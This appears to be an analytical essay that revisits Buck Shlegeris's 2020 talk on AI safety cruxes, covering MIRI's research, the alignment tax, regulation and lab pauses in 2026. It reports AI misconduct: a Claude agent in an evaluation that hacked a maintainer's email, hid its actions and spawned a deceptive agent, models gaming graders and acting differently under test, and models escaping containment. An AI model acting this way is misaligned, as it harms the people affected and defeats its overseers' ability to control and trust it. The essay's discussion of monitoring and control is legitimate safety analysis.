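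Shlegeris's guess about the exchange rate, that many researchers would count a year of work when AGI arrives as worth five or ten years in 2020, sounds like a strong reason to wait. For money it may be one, because a donor can save it. But researchers can't save their time. Someone who does nothing in 2020 does not get an extra year of work when AGI arrives. Shlegeris made a similar point among what he called his "lame" reasons, saying that if you want a large field later you have to build it now, and its researchers need something to do in the meantime. (Field building was also one of Shah's routes to doing good.)

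A student worried that a movement that began too early might fizzle out and be harder to restart when it mattered. Shlegeris agreed that this was a strong consideration. He said some people thought MIRI had already damaged the field by "being crazy on the internet for a long time", so that respectable machine learning researchers now dismissed the subject. AdamShimi countered that breakthroughs usually build on decades of quieter research. If so, the ten-to-one exchange rate between work in the final year and earlier work is misleading, because the later work may be worth that much only if someone has done the earlier work.

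In his comment on *My personal cruxes for working on AI safety*, Matthew Barnett doubted that the early work could be the right kind. He argued that safety engineering usually depends on small details of a system, which are hard to know without seeing its design. Relaxations deliberately leave those details out. He also thought that a 2010 prediction of what AI would look like in 2020 would have been little help in aligning the systems of 2020. To expect a prediction made in 2020 to be more helpful with AGI, you would have to believe that AI had less conceptual distance to cover between 2020 and AGI than it had covered in the previous decade.

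That belief looks more reasonable now than it did then. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) assumes that future AGIs will largely be scaled-up versions of current models, so lessons from those models will carry over. Large language models already existed in 2020, and the leading systems of 2026 descend from them. But if the systems of 2020 were already close to later ones, people studying language models were best placed to do useful early work, and Barnett's objection to relaxations becomes stronger.

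Barnett also said he had found no real system whose safety had depended on extensive abstract reasoning beforehand. He thought computer security came closest to an exception, but that its mathematics could have been developed alongside the computers and that attackers usually exploit something other than a conceptual mistake. The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI found are conceptual, and the replacements took years of mathematics, so cryptography is now a better counterexample than it was in 2020, though it is still only one case.

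### Two to one for MIRI

The fifth crux was that Shlegeris's own research was the good kind of safety research. The students could not judge this because he could not describe his work. Earlier in the talk, a student had pointed out that safety research might accidentally help people build more powerful AI. Shlegeris agreed, and said that perhaps you should not publish everything you come up with. But outsiders can't point out mistakes in research that is kept secret.

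His 50 percent for this crux fit his view of the field. Two months earlier, Shlegeris had asked how anyone should work in a field where at least half the "experts" will think their research direction is misguided. His own answer was largely to trust Soares, and he gave more weight to Soares's opinion than to his own about which technical problems mattered. He could check Soares's thinking in only a few areas, such as parts of physics, where he found it very clever. Being good at physics is only modest evidence of being right about alignment, so the 50 percent depended largely on one colleague's judgment.

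He had chosen between MIRI and Christiano in a similar way. His skills suited MIRI better, since Christiano wanted people who were good at machine learning, but Christiano's fourfold estimate was a reason to choose Christiano. Shlegeris said he then "crunched some numbers" about how likely each side was to be right. He considered Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, Soares and Christiano all much smarter than himself. "That's two to one", he told the students, admitting that this did not make him sound very virtuous.

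Shlegeris did not give the numbers, but an example shows how the count could matter. Suppose MIRI's leaders thought as little of Christiano's research as he did of theirs, and work on the wrong approach was worth a quarter as much as work on the right one. If MIRI had a two in three chance of being right, the job there would be worth 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/4, or 0.75, and the job with Christiano would be worth 0.5. If both sides were equally likely to be right, the two jobs would be worth the same, and the choice would depend on Shlegeris's skills. Yudkowsky and Soares worked together and shared many views, so counting them as two independent votes gives MIRI too much credit.

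By the time of the talk, Shlegeris had moved towards Christiano's view of the world "in a lot of ways", but he stayed at MIRI because the work suited his skills. In the example above, if Christiano's chance of being right rose to two in three, Shlegeris would have to be at least one and a half times as productive at MIRI to justify staying. He suspected Christiano would tell him to leave technical research altogether and help build the AI safety movement.

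### What happened to the research

MIRI (2020) reviewed its main research program, begun in 2017, eleven months after the talk. Soares said the part that excited him most was an attempt to find new, practical foundations for AI that people could align. These foundations would not depend on gradient descent, the method modern machine learning uses to repeatedly adjust a neural network and reduce its errors. In December 2019, MIRI had reported "steady progress" but disappointing concrete results. A year later, Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus.

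Soares was unsure whether the problem was the project's execution, the difficulty of the subject, or the theory behind it. He also thought they were working too slowly, given how soon AGI might come. Some staff left, others tried to rescue the work, and others moved on to new experiments. MIRI's leaders remained just as pessimistic about most of the alternatives other researchers had proposed.

Shlegeris never said publicly what he was working on, so we can't be certain that it failed too. It probably did, because he had said that he mostly worked on MIRI's undisclosed research, and the 2017 program was MIRI's largest focus. If "the good kind" meant research that makes progress, the fifth crux was probably false. If it meant research aimed at the right problem, the crux might still be true, since poor execution was one of Soares's three possible explanations for the failure, and he still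 had some hope in the theory. Either way, the person whose judgment Shlegeris had relied on no longer thought the project was worth his main effort.

MIRI later lost confidence in the third crux as well. In 2023 it put policy and communications ahead of research, a change it explained publicly in January 2024. Its leaders thought it very unlikely that alignment research would progress fast enough to prevent human extinction. They wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards AI that is smarter than humans, and were encouraged by how seriously the public and politicians were taking the danger. Soares and Yudkowsky also argued that humanity should first make people smarter, for example through brain emulation, and leave alignment to those smarter people. MIRI continued some technical research, partly in case a halt gave that work enough time to succeed.

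By then Shlegeris was at Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. He and Greenblatt spend nearly four hours discussing Redwood's work and other topics in *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, and Shlegeris wrote that he was glad to have a public record of so much of Redwood's history. He had not been able to give the Stanford students a similar account of MIRI.

### Relying on facts about machine learning

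Redwood's approach also differs from the advice he gave at Stanford. A student had asked whether safety researchers needed to follow current machine learning, since many people at MIRI seemed dismissive of it. Shlegeris replied that a safety method should never rely on specific facts about how machine learning works, because those facts may stop being true as systems get smarter. He thought there wasn't much else to know about machine learning, so researchers could treat it as the ideal neural network of his relaxation and ignore most of the rest.

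He still thought that they should learn some machine learning, for the same reason that students of abstract algebra should look at examples. Studying a real system might reveal that a grand theory is "totally false". He thought there was a 50-50 chance that he should spend more time on machine learning himself. Another student pointed out that the argument applies to any assumption that might fail in future, and Shlegeris agreed. Taken literally, the argument would leave safety researchers with very few assumptions they could use.

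Recent experience supports his worry. One of the easiest ways to monitor a model is to read the reasoning it writes before it answers, which works only if the model does its important thinking in writing. Developers have relied on this fact about machine learning, but it is becoming less true. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

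But they have responded by studying the models more closely. Lindsey's team is putting more work into tools that inspect a model's internal activity directly. Over the past year, it has moved from seeking a complete account of how neural networks work to research that can help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Nanda and his colleagues at Google DeepMind describe a similar change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. They stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole models and turned to specific problems where experiments can show whether they are making progress. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* goes further and nearly reverses Shlegeris's rule, doubting that methods which show no sign of working on current models will work on future ones.

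Redwood's work on AI control, meaning safeguards designed to work even if a model tries to get around them, combines the two approaches. The safeguards don't depend on the model having good goals, which fits Shlegeris's caution in 2020. But researchers test them on real models. A safeguard that works against one model may fail against a more capable successor, so researchers have to keep repeating the tests, much as cryptographers keep attacking their own schemes.

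## Would AI developers use a good solution, and what if they did not?

During the discussion of early research in *My personal cruxes for working on AI safety*, a student accepted the analogy with secure software but said that even if researchers make progress, developers still have to hear about it, find it worth the trouble and decide to use it. Shlegeris said he was happy to call this crux four.

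His answer depended on the alignment tax, the extra cost or delay of building an aligned AI instead of an unaligned one. If the tax were only 10 percent, and anyone who thought about it for a day could understand why the system was safe, he put more than 50 percent on the builders of AGI using the solution. He based this on conversations with people in the field. Staff at DeepMind and OpenAI told him they wanted aligned AI because they didn't want to kill everyone, and he believed them. He also sometimes talked to senior researchers and would think, "they're not a saint, but they're a solid person".

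This is fair evidence about what those people wanted but weaker evidence about what they would build, because someone can build a dangerous system without wanting to hurt anybody. Shlegeris described the dangerous product as "subtly unaligned", and its builders might believe it was safe.

At the end of the talk, he gave 70 percent to a looser form of the crux, that "goodish people" might use alignment solutions if the solutions were good enough. If "good enough" includes having a small alignment tax, the number fits his earlier estimate, but then none of the other cruxes directly addresses how likely such a solution is. If "good enough" doesn't include that, 70 percent looks too high, since he expected the tax to be large.

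### Ten times the price, or three years

Shlegeris was much more worried about a world in which a subtly unaligned AI costs $10 billion, an aligned one costs $100 billion, and both prices halve every year. In that world, somebody might spend the $10 billion before anyone else spent the $100 billion.

After one year the unaligned system costs $5 billion and the aligned one $50 billion, and after three years they cost $1.25 billion and $12.5 billion. The aligned system's price falls to $10 billion after log₂ 10, or about 3.3, years. A developer with $10 billion can therefore build the unaligned system now or wait until then for the aligned one. By that time the unaligned system costs $1 billion, still a tenth as much, and many more people can afford it. A careful developer could avoid the wait by spending more, but would need ten times the budget of its richest careless rival.

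The case he found "even scarier", and actually likely, was that the aligned AI would take about three years longer to build. This is close to the delay in the money example. By the same conversion, the 10 percent tax he was optimistic about equals a delay of log₂ 1.1, or 0.14, years, which is about seven weeks. The delay he expected is more than twenty times as long. Careful developers could take the extra three years if they were three years ahead of everyone else, but he didn't think they would be.

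Another student argued that safety would cost far more than 10 percent, since a whole team would have to work out how to do it, and that people who didn't care would finish much sooner. When the student asked how bad this was, Shlegeris replied, "I don't know. Pretty bad?"

### The disaster he never narrates

These remarks imply a path to disaster. Several groups are trying to build AGI, and safe AGI is more expensive or takes longer to build. A group that is in a hurry, or that doubts the warnings, builds an unsafe one first. It then starts reshaping the world toward something other than what humans want, and nobody can stop it.

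Shlegeris never laid out this scenario in full, and he explained the last step least. He didn't say how a machine would come to have such an aim, or why its makers would fail to notice. Someone who doubts that machines would ever act against people will find little in the talk to change their mind.

Paul Christiano, who helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's ratings of their answers, gave a fuller account in the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. According to *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026), he said that this training rewards a model for getting a high score, which is different from helping people, and that more capable models are learning to game the grading. His example came from a safety evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute. A Claude agent working on an assigned challenge posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers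 share software. When the code's maintainers got in its way, it hid what it had done and hacked a maintainer's email. It also created a second agent, which posed as a user of the product and argued that the request was reasonable.

The case shows how a system can come to treat people as obstacles without anybody intending it. It doesn't show a machine seeking power for its own sake, because the agent was pursuing a task that people had given it. Tests may not reveal the problem. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports that Christiano also said models can recognise when somebody is testing them and already adjust their behaviour to what they think the evaluator wants. A developer could therefore get good test results from the kind of subtly unaligned system that Shlegeris feared.

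In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano expects better graders and fixes for known tricks to help for the next few generations of models. But he thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping people in control of superintelligence. If he is right, developers can make models somewhat safer now for a small tax, but nobody can say how large the tax would be for the solution Shlegeris had in mind.

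*Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes Christiano defining a takeover as AI systems being in control of Earth, with any person who tried to stop them as powerless as someone trying to stop the US military. He put the chance of this within three years at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. He told Patel that the risk for the next year was nearer 10 percent than 1 percent.

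### Why a firm might decline

A student at Stanford pointed out that almost any software company will praise good security and then neglect it. Shlegeris agreed and said "that's how we might all die". He still thought people would be fine if the aligned system cost only 10 percent more.

In the comments on *My personal cruxes for working on AI safety*, Neel Nanda found the comparison with security very compelling and thought the situation was worse for subtle problems. Much of what MIRI worried about sounded weird to him, though he could "maybe buy" it, and he was much less confident that companies would invest heavily in preventing speculative dangers. Since he also thought safety research mattered most for subtle problems, its most useful results would be the ones developers were least likely to adopt. Shlegeris's condition that a person can grasp the solution in a day doesn't fully answer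 this objection, because developers also have to believe in the problem, which may take more than a day.

Nanda was more hopeful about one large project, such as a carefully considered $100 billion deployment, than about cheap AGI used everywhere. By Shlegeris's figures, a project of that size becomes unnecessary within a few years.

Sam Clarke accepted the fourth crux for a system that pursues a single goal without limit, since nobody would want to release one. He was less sure about a gradual loss of control, in which companies hand more and more decisions to AI systems and some of those systems come to seek influence. Life may keep improving for much of that time, so a company might have little reason to choose a system aligned with complicated human values over one aligned with profit. There would be no single unsafe project to stop, and no moment when a developer had to decide whether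 to risk killing everyone. This is a serious gap, because the good intentions Shlegeris relied on work best when people can see that the decision is theirs.

### Three TPU pods and a licence

A student asked whether some dangerous or crazy person would eventually use AGI to cause havoc, even if most people are decent. Shlegeris answered that in the long run nobody can be allowed to have the ability to kill everyone. He said humanity would have to either modify people so that nobody wants to do it or regulate the technology so that nobody can. He compared this to smallpox, noting that the US government already employs people who will arrest anyone trying to make it.

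For AI, governments would need to control computing power. If a system that could kill everyone needed, say, three TPU pods (large clusters of Google's AI chips), the law could forbid anyone to have three without a licence. Governments might even run all the pods themselves, as Shlegeris said they do with plutonium. A commenter, MichaelA, compared this to Nick Bostrom's "vulnerable world" hypothesis, that at some level of technology civilisation almost certainly gets devastated unless it has far stronger preventive policing and global governance than today.

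Shlegeris doubted that governments could do this. He thought it was really hard to get them to do complicated things correctly, and said he would feel "pretty screwed" if his safety depended on politicians understanding why and how to regulate TPU pods. So his long-term answer requires the kind of government action he hoped not to need. The two views are consistent only if careful developers can build advanced AI first and regulation can come later, perhaps with help from aligned AI.

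The regulator's job would be even harder if prices fell as in his example, where a system that costs $10 billion today would cost about $10 million after ten halvings. If the fall came from better methods rather than cheaper chips, the amount of hardware needed to build the system would shrink in the same proportion. Licensing would then have to cover much smaller amounts of hardware, and inspectors would have to watch a growing number of ordinary data centres.

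### If a billionaire ruled the world

Even a perfectly aligned AI could still do harm if the people who control it have bad intentions. Shlegeris considered an extreme case in which someone gave an American billionaire "10 squillion dollars" and the power to rule the world. For most American billionaires, he thought there was at least a 70 percent chance that this would go "really solidly well", especially if they could ask their AGI what they should do. He explained in a note that billionaires, like most people, would rather do good than bad, other things being equal, and that powerful technology might help them tell the difference. He hoped for something better than rule by a random billionaire, but thought it was worth being realistic about how bad such rule would be compared with the alternatives.

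A student disagreed, saying that the richest 1 percent already ruled the country and weren't doing very good things with it. The student said Elon Musk might not be evil, but it would be frightening to see AGI in the hands of somebody like the Rockefellers. Shlegeris repeated his best guess that very rich people were reasonably good. Neither offered much evidence, and how people behave while they compete for money and influence may be a poor guide to how they would behave with unlimited amounts of both. They could behave better, because they could be generous without losing anything, or worse, because nobody could restrain them.

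The best counterexample, which Shlegeris gave himself, is that technology made people richer but also let them harm far more farm animals. He thought this was a "weird fluke", because most people would prefer not to torture animals and would stop if they were rich enough.

The billionaire claim adds a condition to the fourth crux. If the 70 percent for that crux doesn't already cover whether whoever controls the AI is good, another factor of 0.7 lowers the product of the whole chain from 14 to about 10 percent. Shlegeris's phrase "goodish people" suggests that he had already counted at least some of this.

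Shlegeris sounds much less hopeful on the Redwood podcast, released in 2026, when he and Greenblatt discuss how well the future might go if AI doesn't take over. He says two other uncertainties each matter to him about as much as takeover, or possibly more: whether some people will gain far too much power, and whether people will make terrible choices even if that doesn't happen. As a child he assumed that if AI didn't kill everyone, the future would be very good. He no longer expects that, mainly because he has thought about what different nations are likely to want and doesn't like it. He can now imagine factory farming continuing on Earth after people have settled other stars.

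Greenblatt puts the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI at 35 percent, and the chance of any catastrophe, including a seizure of power by people who do very bad things with it, at 50 percent. He guesses that even a world under governments as democratic as France's would achieve only 10 or 20 percent of the good it could. The podcast is technically consistent with the 2020 claim, since a 70 percent chance of a good outcome leaves up to 30 percent for a bad one, almost as large as Greenblatt's figure for takeover. But in 2020 Shlegeris used the number to reassure the students, and he now treats this kind of danger as a leading concern.

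### Ten people with 3 percent of the computers

In 2025 Shlegeris told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that the danger from misaligned AI seemed easier to address than it had five years earlier, but that he now expected companies to do much less about it.

Shlegeris (2025), in *Ten people on the inside*, described what that might look like at a company that occasionally talks about the risks of AGI but doesn't take misalignment seriously. Ten of its staff do take it seriously. They have perhaps 3 percent of the company's computing budget, and can keep working only while it is easier for the company to leave them alone than to fire them. If a safety measure makes a colleague's work harder, the company will drop it. Shlegeris thought this "scarily plausible", either at the leading company or, if several companies are level, at some of them. He still thought that ten such people were much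 better than none.

The alignment tax in this scenario is partly the inconvenience to colleagues. In 2020 Shlegeris thought developers would probably accept a 10 percent higher cost, whereas these ten people can ask for almost nothing. Some commenters thought even this was too generous. One, citing experience at Google, estimated the budget at 0.3 percent and argued that almost no useful safety measure leaves everyone else's work undisturbed. The objection about disturbing others' work matters more, because the same commenter thought 0.3 percent was enough for useful safety research.

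### Twenty-five days

OpenAI's conduct in 2026 was better than this scenario would suggest. In August, Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reported that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its closed environment. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two reasons for caution: a security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and early signs that the coming Astra model might reach OpenAI's "Critical" level of hacking ability. Axios reported that this pause covered some reinforcement learning and would last two weeks. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes a second pause, from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet.

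The two pauses add up to about 25 days, roughly half of the seven weeks that a 10 percent tax would add in Shlegeris's example. They support his view that developers will make small sacrifices for safety, though OpenAI paused after things had gone wrong, and did so to improve containment rather than to adopt a solution to alignment. They provide little evidence about whether any company would accept a three-year delay.

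During the second pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. Ideally the documents would be safety cases, structured arguments from evidence, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI called these an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as in those industries. Christiano has joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, which gives a prominent critic of the current pace some influence over the company.

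Competition, however, gives developers a reason not to use a good solution. An AI-assisted news summary, *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), describes OpenAI's proposal that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities, and show that their safeguards are adequate before passing each limit. OpenAI argues that a developer who holds back alone can lose ground to rivals, and says its own pause hurt its competitive position. Shared limits would spread the alignment tax across the industry, so accepting it would no longer mean falling behind. But the proposal doesn't specify where the first limit lies or how a company would show that its safeguards are adequate.

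Christiano, whom Gibbs quotes, thinks developers should slow down immediately, and gives "not training GPT-7" as an example. He blames the attitude "if I don't do this, someone else will" for keeping companies going even when they recognise problems. He also told Patel that the leading companies' security is too weak for a slowdown to be safe, because someone might steal the models or the methods for building them. In Shlegeris's example, such a theft would immediately eliminate a careful developer's three-year lead.

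A binding law could make every American developer accept the tax. In its December 2026 article *The strongest AI bills yet*, the AI policy publication Transformer counted three major proposals in the US Congress. All three would let the government block dangerous models, and none is law. One, a draft called the SAFE AI Act, would also let the government limit how fast AI capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months, and Christiano sees about a one in three chance of superintelligence within 12 months if nobody slows down.
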